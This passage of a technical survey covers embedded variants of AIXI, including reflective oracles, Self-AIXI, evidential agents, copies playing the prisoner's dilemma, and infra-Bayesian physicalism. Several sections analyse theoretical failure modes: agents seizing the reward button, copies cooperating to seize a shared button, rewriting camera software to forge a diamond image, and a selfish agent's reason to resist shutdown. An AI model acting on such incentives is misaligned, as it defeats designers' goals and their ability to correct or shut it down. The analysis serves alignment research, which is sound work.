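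Some programs run forever without an output. The oracle may divide the missing probability between 0 and 1 in any consistent way. A program can estimate any of these probabilities by querying the oracle about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten queries narrow it down to an interval of width 1/1,024.

### Reflective AIXI

Also in 2015, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used this oracle to define reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that can query the oracle, and it chooses the best action under a weighted mixture of them.

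Unlike AIXI's choice, this choice is one that such a program can make. Suppose left and right have expected rewards $V_L$ and $V_R$, both between 0 and 1. The program constructs a second program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{1 + V_L - V_R}{2}$$

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. For expected rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers "yes" and the agent goes left. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may choose at random. A world that contains reflective AIXI, or several copies of it, can therefore be one of reflective AIXI's own hypotheses.

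The argument that AIXI is incomputable relied on a world that predicts the agent's action and rewards it for doing something else. Reflective AIXI can operate in such a world. Suppose the world runs a copy of the agent, whose coin tosses are independent of the agent's, and gives a reward of 1 whenever the two press different buttons. If the agent presses left with probability $q$, so does the copy, and the expected reward is $q$ for pressing right and $1 - q$ for pressing left. An agent that knows this world always presses the better button, so the only stable solution is $q = 1/2$, where the buttons are equally good and the oracle decides by coin toss.

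Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. Reflective AIXI, which can model itself, therefore has limit-computable action probabilities, whereas ordinary AIXI's are known to be limit-computable only if it may act slightly suboptimally.

The 2016 paper also addressed a problem in game theory that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. Suppose two players learn about each other by Bayesian updating, each starting with a list of strategies the other might use. Learning works if the other player's real strategy is on the list. But a player's best strategy depends on its beliefs. Adding the first player's best strategy to the second player's list changes the second player's beliefs, and may change its best strategy to one that is missing from the first player's list. The problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best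 responses to beliefs about that set. Strategies that consult a reflective oracle form such a set.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) report in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that neither the statement nor the proof of the 2016 paper's solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem was fully correct. They prove that when players repeat a known game forever, their behaviour comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the players do not know the game either, the proof requires them to explore by acting on randomly chosen hypotheses, as some variants of AIXI do. Wyeth and colleagues also show that all these strategies are limit-computable.

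Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, however, classifies it as separate from its environment because it updates its beliefs only on percepts. Its hypotheses can contain a perfect copy of the agent, but they take the agent's own action as an input, so the agent doesn't treat that action as evidence about what the copy will do.

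### Planning one step ahead

AIXI also assumes that its future self will always choose the best action. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), drop this assumption. Their agent, Self-AIXI, predicts its later actions from its record of earlier ones. It has one mixture of candidate environments $\nu$, which it updates on percepts, and another of candidate policies $\pi$ that it might be following, which it updates on actions. Its choice after a history $h$ is

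$$a := \arg\max_{a}\; \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h) \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\; Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h, a)$$

where $\omega$ and $w$ are the current weights, and $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$ is the discounted reward the agent expects in environment $\nu$ if it takes action $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards. Self-AIXI maximises over the present action only.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of an agent on an island that can stay put or jump into the water. Once in the water, it can swim to a better island or sink. If reaching the other island is worth 1, drowning 0 and staying 0.4, an agent that thinks it is 50% likely to swim values jumping at 0.5, so it jumps. Swimming is then its best next action, so it swims. If similar choices come up again, it will be more confident that it will choose well. As its self-model gradually comes to reflect these improvements, planning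 one step ahead can have the effect of planning many steps ahead.

If staying is worth 0.6, the agent never jumps, so it never learns that it would have swum. AIXI would jump in both cases because it assumes that it will swim.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to AIXI's under two assumptions. First, Self-AIXI's real policy must be among its candidate policies. They gave no universal class of policies with this property, but reflective oracles provide one. Second, an unusual action must not lead to situations where the self-model's predicted behaviour is, on average, much worse than the best behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average shortfall after the worst such action can be only about 1% larger than after an action the self-model would predict. The island example violates this condition when staying is worth 0.6, because the shortfall is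 zero on land and 0.5 in the water.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that the second assumption would hold for Self-AIXI except in some exotic cases. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproved this using a dogmatic prior like Leike and Hutter's. For some universal machine and some computable environment, an agent that has a universal prior and looks a fixed number of steps ahead never converges to the policy that is best by its own beliefs, however large that number is. Still, in Catt and colleagues' experiments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI beat a comparable approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

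### Radiation and self-trust

An agent may have good reason to doubt that it will act as planned. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its processor and makes it misbehave. Suppose entering one of these rooms and behaving properly is worth 1, misbehaving there is worth 0, and staying outside is worth 0.6. The robot misbehaves on half its visits. AIXI would still value entering at 1 after any number of failures, because it assumes it will follow its plan to behave properly. An agent that predicts its actions from its past behavior would come to value entering at 0.5 and stay outside.

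Wyeth proposes an agent for such cases that combines a reflective oracle with joint AIXI's single distribution over actions and percepts. After a history $h$ of $k-1$ steps, it takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge k} \gamma^{\,t-k}\, r_t \;\Big|\; h, a\Big]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The expectation includes its own later actions as it predicts them, along with any corruption it has learned to expect. Wyeth argues that the agent will still choose well if noise replaces each chosen action with another at a small, fixed rate.

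This remedy differs from Wyeth's earlier proposal, in which the agent recalculates what it meant to do. If a fault always swaps left and right, the earlier agent can learn to choose right in order to go left. The new agent keeps choosing left because its formula ranks actions as the history records them, after the swap. Wyeth considers this acceptable because the formula still identifies the action the agent wants.

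This agent's self-doubt keeps it out of the radioactive room but could also keep it on the island. Wyeth tried to prove that the agent would act almost optimally if it were nearly certain that it would keep following its own formula. Wyeth has since marked the proof as broken, because it mishandles the value of actions the agent would not take, and now doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

Another problem is that an agent that reads its own source code might become certain of its next action. It would then normally have to divide by zero to evaluate any other action. Wyeth's agent avoids this because its distribution gives every finite history a positive probability. But its estimate for an action it will almost certainly not take depends on very improbable programs, and how it would act in this situation is an open question.

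Like AIXI, this agent has unlimited computing power. Wyeth now thinks the theory of AIXI cannot directly explain how an agent should ration its thinking, because such an agent never needs a calculator or a notepad. A real embedded agent, which is smaller than its world, does need them.

### Agents that meet their own copies

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025), from a team based mainly at Google, focuses on how such agents interact. Each of an agent's hypotheses is a "universe" that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent updates its beliefs on both, as joint AIXI does.

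Suppose two copies of one agent play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other copy does, an agent gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so causal reasoning recommends defecting.

An agent that treats its action as evidence about its opponent's action may cooperate instead. Suppose it assigns probability $\beta$ to its opponent being an identical copy, and $1-\beta$ to the opponent's policy being an independent draw from its prior. The probability that the opponent cooperates is then higher by $\beta$ if the agent cooperates than if it defects. This raises the agent's expected payoff by $2\beta$, while cooperating itself reduces it by 1, so the agent cooperates once $\beta$ exceeds 1/2.

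Both agents might start with $\beta = 0.2$, without knowing that they are copies. They defect in the first round, but their identical moves are evidence that they are copies. Suppose a policy drawn from the prior would defect in the first round with probability 0.5, in both of the first two rounds with probability 0.3 and in all of the first three with probability 0.2. Then $\beta$ rises to 0.33, 0.45 and 0.56, and both agents cooperate from the fourth round on. With a lower starting value they might defect forever, because an independent opponent could have a policy that always defects, and matching defections cannot rule out such an opponent.

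The starting value of $\beta$ comes from the prior, and a prior that favours short programs favours copies. If a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated policies of that length take about 2,000 bits, but two copies take little more than 1,000. The Google team measures the similarity between a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$, which may contain other agents, by

$$S = \log_2 \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

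where $\lambda$ is the universe they form together and $w$ is the prior weight. $S$ is zero if the agent considers its policy and environment independent. For the two copies, it is roughly 1,000 bits. The team proves that, whichever universal machine defines the prior, some policies and environments have an $S$ as large as one likes. An agent with such a prior therefore cannot treat its policy as independent of the rest of the world, though the theorem does not show that $\beta$ will exceed 1/2 in any particular game.

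The team calls a stable outcome of such reasoning a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is optimal by its own beliefs and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. The team proves that agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game if their hypotheses include the true universe and they give every possible history a nonzero probability. The proof assumes that the agents see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. Mutual cooperation between copies can be such an equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium of a single round.

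To keep the true universe among the hypotheses, the team uses either a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor, whose existence it proves. Programs can query the inductor for the probability that the universal mixture gives to the next bit, even though the mixture includes programs that make such queries. Some probability is missing because some programs never output anything. A reflective oracle assigns this probability to the outputs 0 or 1, but the inductor does not. However, all agents that use the same inductor must share a prior, and they can plan only approximately and for a limited number of steps.

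Outside repeated games, the equilibrium result is much weaker. The team proves that any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. As with a dogmatic prior, an agent may believe that deviating would be catastrophic and so never test that belief.

The distinction between embedded and separate agents also becomes less clear. An AIXI-like agent could cooperate with its copy because it believes its environment copies its moves. This belief gets the causes wrong but leads to the same behaviour. Wyeth similarly found that, for agents with reflective oracles, the single distribution over actions and percepts equals the product of Self-AIXI's two separate mixtures up to a constant factor. He therefore sees the two approaches as differing in their starting assumptions, which evidence can overcome.

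The Google team also let the number of steps its agents plan ahead grow without limit, to try to avoid the failure caused by fixing that number. The agents then approach the policy that is best according to their own beliefs. But an agent that maximises over more of its future actions again assumes that it will control them, so the robot in the radioactive room would go back to expecting itself to behave well.

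### The goal is still reward

| Agent | How it treats its own actions | What it maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | Predicts them together with percepts, but plans all later ones | Reward in its percepts |
| Reflective AIXI | Takes them as inputs, but can model copies of itself | Reward in its percepts |
| Self-AIXI | Predicts them with a separate mixture | Reward in its percepts |
| Wyeth's evidential agent | Predicts them together with percepts | Reward in its percepts |
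| The Google team's agents | Predict them together with percepts, but plan some or all later ones | Reward in their percepts, or a known payoff in repeated games |

None of these changes removes the incentive to seize the reward channel. In the earlier button example, with 100 steps left, working throughout earns 60 and seizing the button earns 97. An agent that predicts its own actions might doubt that it would finish seizing the button. But if it gave up after the three unpaid steps and went back to work, it would still earn 58.2, so a 5% chance of finishing would be enough for it to try. Copies that cooperate because they resemble each other could also cooperate in seizing a button they share.

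The repeated games are a partial exception, because the agents know the payoff for every combination of moves and calculate their own rewards from the moves they see. This amounts to a history-based utility function. The only reason the agents cannot forge its inputs is that the model assumes they see every move correctly.

The Google team's universes also do not give designers a world over which to define a better goal. Mathematically, a universe is an assignment of probabilities to the agent's own actions and percepts, so two programs that generate the same histories with the same probabilities count as the same universe, even if one contains a diamond and the other only a picture of one.

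## Can an agent inside the world be given values about the world?

An embedded agent with values about the world has to locate itself in a description of the world, and its goal has to apply to that description. The versions of AIXI that predict their own actions have no such description. Mennen and Hibbard defined utility over a described world but left the agent outside it. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, Nate Soares, and Vanessa Kosoy have each tried to meet both requirements together.

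### From a time limit to bits on a tape

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, start with an agent outside the world and move it inside step by step. They begin by limiting its computing power. In 1995 Stuart Russell had proposed judging programs by how well they perform on a given machine, where a program that takes too long has to accept a default action. Orseau and Ring combine this idea with AIXI's wide range of environments. At each step, the agent's program $\pi_t$ has a fixed amount of computing time and memory. It receives only the latest observation and returns an action and the program that will run next, so it must write anything it wants to remember into that next program. Its value after a history $h_{<t}$ is

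$$V(\pi_t, h_{<t}) = \sum_{a_t,\,\pi_{t+1}} \pi_t(a_t, \pi_{t+1} \mid o_{t-1}) \sum_{o_t} \rho(o_t \mid h_{<t}\,a_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(h_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, h_{1:t})\big]$$

where $\rho$ gives the probability of each observation, $u$ is the utility of the history and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value.

Next, Orseau and Ring move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can read and overwrite both. As in their earlier model of an agent that can lose its code, a computer outside the world still runs the code. Such an agent can in principle predict that its programmers will give it new sensors. But no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, because for each agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

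In the last step, the environment does the computing too. The agent is now only a string of bits on the environment's tape, and the rules of the environment change those bits as they change any others. With $\pi_t$ standing for the bits at step $t$, the definition becomes

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big], \qquad \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1} V(\pi_1)$$

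where $\pi_1$ can be any initial string up to a chosen length. Actions and observations have disappeared. AIXI's formula takes a maximum at every step, but this one takes a single maximum, over the bits that the programmers write before the agent starts. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers make a genuine choice.

The utility function $u$ also belongs to the programmers, and the agent need not contain it. Orseau and Ring imagine an agent in the Game of Life with a pattern of cells as its "heart", which gliders from outside can destroy. Utility is 1 at each step while the heart survives. Suppose the programmers give equal weight to each of 100 steps and can choose between two initial patterns. The first stays put and has a 5% chance of losing its heart at each step, while the second dodges gliders and has a 1% chance. The heart survives for an average of about 19 of those steps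 in the first pattern and 63 in the second, so the programmers should choose the second, even if nothing in it represents the heart.

The utility function can also depend on the whole environment, for instance on the number of live cells anywhere on the board. The definition therefore lets us judge an agent inside the world by what happens in that world.

Wyeth and Hutter grant that the last step seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. The heart example supports their doubt. On an otherwise empty board, a block of cells that never changes would keep its heart forever, so it would be optimal without learning or deciding anything. Orseau and Ring point out that the best program will handle problems such as self-reference exactly as well as its environment requires. This is true by definition, but it does not explain how.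 Soares also objects that programmers must supply $\rho$, which already contains their beliefs about the world, so the definition does little to explain how an agent should learn which world it is in.

### Soares's two problems

Soares thinks researchers first need an exact statement of the problem that an embedded agent faces. Solomonoff provided one for a predictor outside the world by specifying the possible environments, a score for predictions and a weight for each environment. Soares calls the corresponding problem for an agent inside the world "naturalized induction". The agent must infer from its percepts which universe contains and computes it.

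None of Solomonoff's three choices carries over easily to embedded agents. Every possible environment should contain the agent, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a program to contain another algorithm. The set of environments should also include the real world, even if today's physics turns out to be wrong. It is unclear whether an agent should score better for building a new sensor or for making its surroundings easier to predict. Preferring simple worlds requires a way to measure the simplicity of whatever counts as a possible world.

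Soares's other problem is interaction, in which the agent must achieve goals in the universe that computes it. Scoring an agent requires knowing what it could have done instead. In a game like the one with the hot processor, a box gives an agent one prize, or ten if the agent cracks a code by a long computation, but destroys all the prizes if it detects too much heat. Whether a clever agent could have cracked the code while staying cool depends on its hardware. Scoring also requires a definition of what would have followed from actions the agent does not take, and there is no such definition for embedded agents.

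Soares also argues that the score cannot depend on observations alone, because designers cannot safely assume that forging observations is harder than doing the real task. In a 2002 experiment, a search algorithm meant to design an oscillator instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a radio, which picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. The score must therefore depend on the history of the environment, which brings back the ontology identification problem.

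### The bridge from atoms to pixels

A theory of physics describes particles or fields, but an agent's evidence consists of percepts such as camera pixels. To test the theory, the agent needs a bridge hypothesis, a rule that links states of the world to its percepts. For example, the rule might be that the agent sees green whenever certain transistors are in a certain state.

If one of AIXI's programs simulates a physical world, it must also contain code that turns part of the simulation into percepts. This code is a limited kind of bridge, because it leads only to an output tape. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger argues that AIXI lacks the self-modelling it would need to consider reductive hypotheses, on which its percepts and choices are physical processes. A draft of the post lists "preference solipsism" and a failure to self-improve as further signs of AIXI's separation from the world.

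One commenter doubted that a bridge hypothesis would help and asked where it encodes that one end of the bridge is a "self". The commenter pointed out that AIXI could learn how a magnifying glass changes what its camera shows and still treat itself as separate from the world.

Bensinger also dislikes bridge hypotheses. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* calls them "extremely awkward" because designers would have to draw a permanent line between physical hypotheses and bridges, and might penalise complexity too much on one side of it. Bridges that suit one kind of brain might also fail when the brain gets new hardware for vision.

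### Why a bridge is expensive

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) propose a theory without separate bridge rules. They object that such rules are long, probably longer than the laws of physics, so an agent that prefers short hypotheses has to learn a long one even though the underlying laws are simple.

The preference for short programs can also favour strange hypotheses. Suppose somebody throws a towel over AIXI's camera. One hypothesis is that the world goes on as before, and another is that the laws of physics change when every pixel turns black. Because AIXI's programs already print pixels, this exception is easy to add. If it takes 10 more bits, it gets about a thousandth of the weight of the ordinary hypothesis, and AIXI has no evidence against it until the camera first goes black. To state the same exception in terms of particles, a hypothesis would have to single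 out this camera from everything else in the universe. If that took 1,000 bits, the hypothesis would get $2^{-1000}$ of the weight of the ordinary one.

A defender of AIXI could reply that it makes only a modest number of prediction errors while learning even a long bridge rule. Kosoy and Appel answer that practical learners may need far more experience than this suggests. In a game that rewards only the right password, for instance, each extra digit multiplies the number of possible passwords by ten. They also worry that AIXI could make rare but important errors. A superintelligence elsewhere might run simulations of AIXI's surroundings designed so that a very short rule picks out AIXI's percepts. AIXI could become confident that it was in such a simulation, and its simulators could then mislead it at a crucial moment.

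### Which programs does the universe run?

Infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy and Appel's earlier theory, replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them, and the agent plans for the worst distribution in the set. If the agent knows only that a lottery ticket has a 20% to 50% chance of winning 10, it values the ticket at 2. An embedded agent cannot model its whole world, but it can use a set of distributions to describe the regularities it has found and leave the rest open.

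In the physicalist version, each hypothesis is a joint belief about physics and computation. The physical part covers everything that happens in the universe, in whatever terms the hypothesis uses. The computational part gives an output for every program, since the agent cannot work them all out in advance. The two parts are linked. For example, if somebody types 7 × 9 into a working calculator, the number displayed depends on what 7 × 9 is.

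Kosoy and Appel use such links to determine which programs the universe runs. They suppose that a program outputs 0, then that it outputs 1, and compare the physical worlds that a hypothesis predicts in each case. If the worlds differ, the universe runs the program; otherwise, nothing physical depends on the program's output. The "bridge transform" extracts this information from a hypothesis.

Consider a single program with an unknown output. Let $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ be the probability distributions over physical states for outputs 0 and 1. The probability that the universe runs the program is then at least

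$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_x \big|\phi_0(x) - \phi_1(x)\big|$$

where $x$ ranges over the physical states. Suppose a lamp lights up with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The sum has two terms, |0.2 − 0.9| for "on" and |0.8 − 0.1| for "off", so the result is 0.7. The universe runs the program with a probability of at least 70%.

This test requires the agent to be uncertain about the output. Kosoy notes that the universe always counts as running "2 + 2", because there is no other possible output to compare.

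### How the agent finds itself

The agent knows its own source code, and that code together with a history of actions and percepts is also a program, which outputs the next action. The agent can therefore apply the same test to itself. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy gives the example of an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent first supposes that it would raise its left hand on seeing the room, and then that it would raise its right. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the universe runs the agent's code with the red room as input, so the agent should expect to see the room. The agent's code thus serves as a bridge rule.

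It makes no difference how many copies of the agent see the same thing. Kosoy argues that nobody can count copies consistently. Two servers running the agent in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is unclear whether one machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors counts as one copy or two.

To evaluate a policy, the agent supposes that its code follows that policy and works out the worst expected loss. It chooses a policy on this basis. But someone might simulate the agent with false memories, and the agent would be unable to learn anything if it had to allow for this whenever it remembered something. Kosoy and Appel therefore have it treat an action as its own only if the universe has also run its code on every earlier part of the remembered history.

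Kosoy and Appel argue that AIXI does not have physicalism among its hypotheses, even though the universal prior covers every computable way of predicting percepts. The physicalist way of predicting percepts depends on the agent's source code, and AIXI has none because no program computes it. A computable agent of similar ability would have source code, but the code would be long, so a prior that favours short programs would give physicalism very little weight. For the same reason, there is no obvious "physicalist AIXI".

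### A loss defined on computations

A physicalist agent tries to minimise a loss function, whereas other agents in this field have a utility function. The loss depends on which computations the universe runs and what they output. An agent that cares about Alice would look for the computation that is Alice, and a selfish agent would look for its own code running with pleasant inputs.

To make an agent that wants diamonds, designers would choose a theory of physics in which they can define a diamond, and write a program that simulates matter under that theory. The loss is low if the universe runs this simulation for a history with many diamonds. The agent can describe the universe in terms of quantum fields the designers have never heard of, because it only has to determine whether those fields run the designers' program.

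Kosoy and Appel considered defining the loss on physical states. But hypotheses describe those states in different terms, so each would need a further rule to translate its description into one about diamonds. The towel problem would return in a new form, since a hypothesis could add, with little extra complexity, that physics changes when all diamonds are red.

Their solution makes the agent value a simulation of a thing as much as the thing itself. Kosoy told Filan that one can find this objectionable or liberating. It seems more natural for people than for diamonds, because people's thoughts and relationships may matter whatever the people are made of.

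### Why more computation is always better

In the 2021 theory, the agent can be certain that the universe runs a program but never that it doesn't. Any description of the world might leave out finer details that run further programs. Because the agent plans for the worst case, it gains nothing by trying to prevent a computation, which might be running somewhere anyway. Its loss can therefore never rise when the universe runs more computations. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

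Suppose an agent can only have the experience of a red room, a green room, both or neither. If $L$ is its loss, the principle requires

$$L(\text{neither}) \ge L(\text{red}) \ge L(\text{both}), \qquad L(\text{neither}) \ge L(\text{green}) \ge L(\text{both})$$

even if the agent would find the red room unbearable. Death is therefore the worst outcome for a selfish agent, which gives it a reason to resist being shut down. An agent that cares about others would consider the destruction of everything at least as bad as any amount of suffering, and could never regard an additional, separate world as a change for the worse.

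Most people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel thought the most plausible explanation was that people are not perfect physicalists. They also considered that the theory might be wrong, that an agent can never be sure death is the end, or that people should accept the principle. They argued that the practical harm might be small, because an AI with a user's values would rarely have to choose between destroying everything and something worse. A year later, Kosoy still considered the principle the strongest objection to the theory.

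*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), whose mathematics comes from Kosoy, removes the principle with a "conservative" bridge transform. Of the possibilities the original transform allows, the new one starts from those in which the universe runs as little as possible. The agent can then conclude that the universe does not run a particular program, and its loss function can count suffering as worse than nothing.

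With this change, learning more can introduce a new possibility, when it should only rule possibilities out. Suppose there is only one possible physical state, and the agent has no idea whether a program outputs 1 or 2. The conservative transform implies that the universe does not run the program, since nothing physical depends on the output. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, the transform implies that the universe does run it. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair in 2021 and expected this defect to interfere with learning. It remains unclear whether it does, because the 2025 post lists the lack of a learning theory for physicalist agents as the biggest remaining gap.

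The original theory also described only finite sets of classical physical states. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* outlines an extension to quantum physics but still calls the framework "somewhat tentative". Outside criticism has been sparse. Several readers of the 2021 post wrote that the mathematics kept them from assessing it, and Wyeth and Hutter exclude the framework from their survey of embedded versions of AIXI.

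### An agent that can rewrite its camera

Suppose designers want a diamond, and their agent has one action left. It can try to build a diamond, which works 80% of the time, or rewrite its camera's software to show a picture of one. Which it chooses depends on what the designers score.

| Proposal | What the designers score | Expected score for building | Expected score for rewriting the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
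| Orseau and Ring | Diamonds in the environment | 0.8 | 0 |
| Orseau and Ring | The image in the agent's memory | 0.8 | 1 |
| Soares | Diamonds in the environment's history | 0.8 | 0 |
| Kosoy and Appel | Whether the universe runs a diamond computation | 0.8 | 0 |
| Kosoy and Appel | Whether the agent's code receives the image | 0.8 | 1 |

For Orseau and Ring, the camera's software and the agent's code are both bits in the environment. Even if the designers base the score on real diamonds, the best initial program might value only pictures of diamonds and build a real one because it does not know how to rewrite the camera's software. The definition therefore lets the designers set a goal about the world without ensuring that the agent shares it.

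The forged picture does not count as a success in Soares's interaction problem, but it might earn a good score in naturalized induction. An agent scored on predicting its percepts would have the same reason to rewrite the software as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent has to use the delusion box. The agent would also have to change its bridge hypothesis when the software changes. If it still took such an image to mean that a diamond is in front of the lens, it would fool itself.

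The physicalist agent can avoid this mistake. A good model of the workshop includes the camera's software, so it predicts that the agent's code will receive the picture whether or not there is a diamond. Rewriting that software would not change the agent's goal either, because the agent's loss is defined on computations, not on a particular image format. But the theory's guarantees assume that the agent's memory is intact, so they would not cover an agent that also erased its record of rewriting the software.

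If the workshop has a powerful enough computer, the physicalist agent could also disappoint its designers by using it to run their own simulation of matter, with a large diamond in it. This would satisfy the agent's loss function as well as a real diamond would, even though the camera would correctly show no diamond in the workshop.
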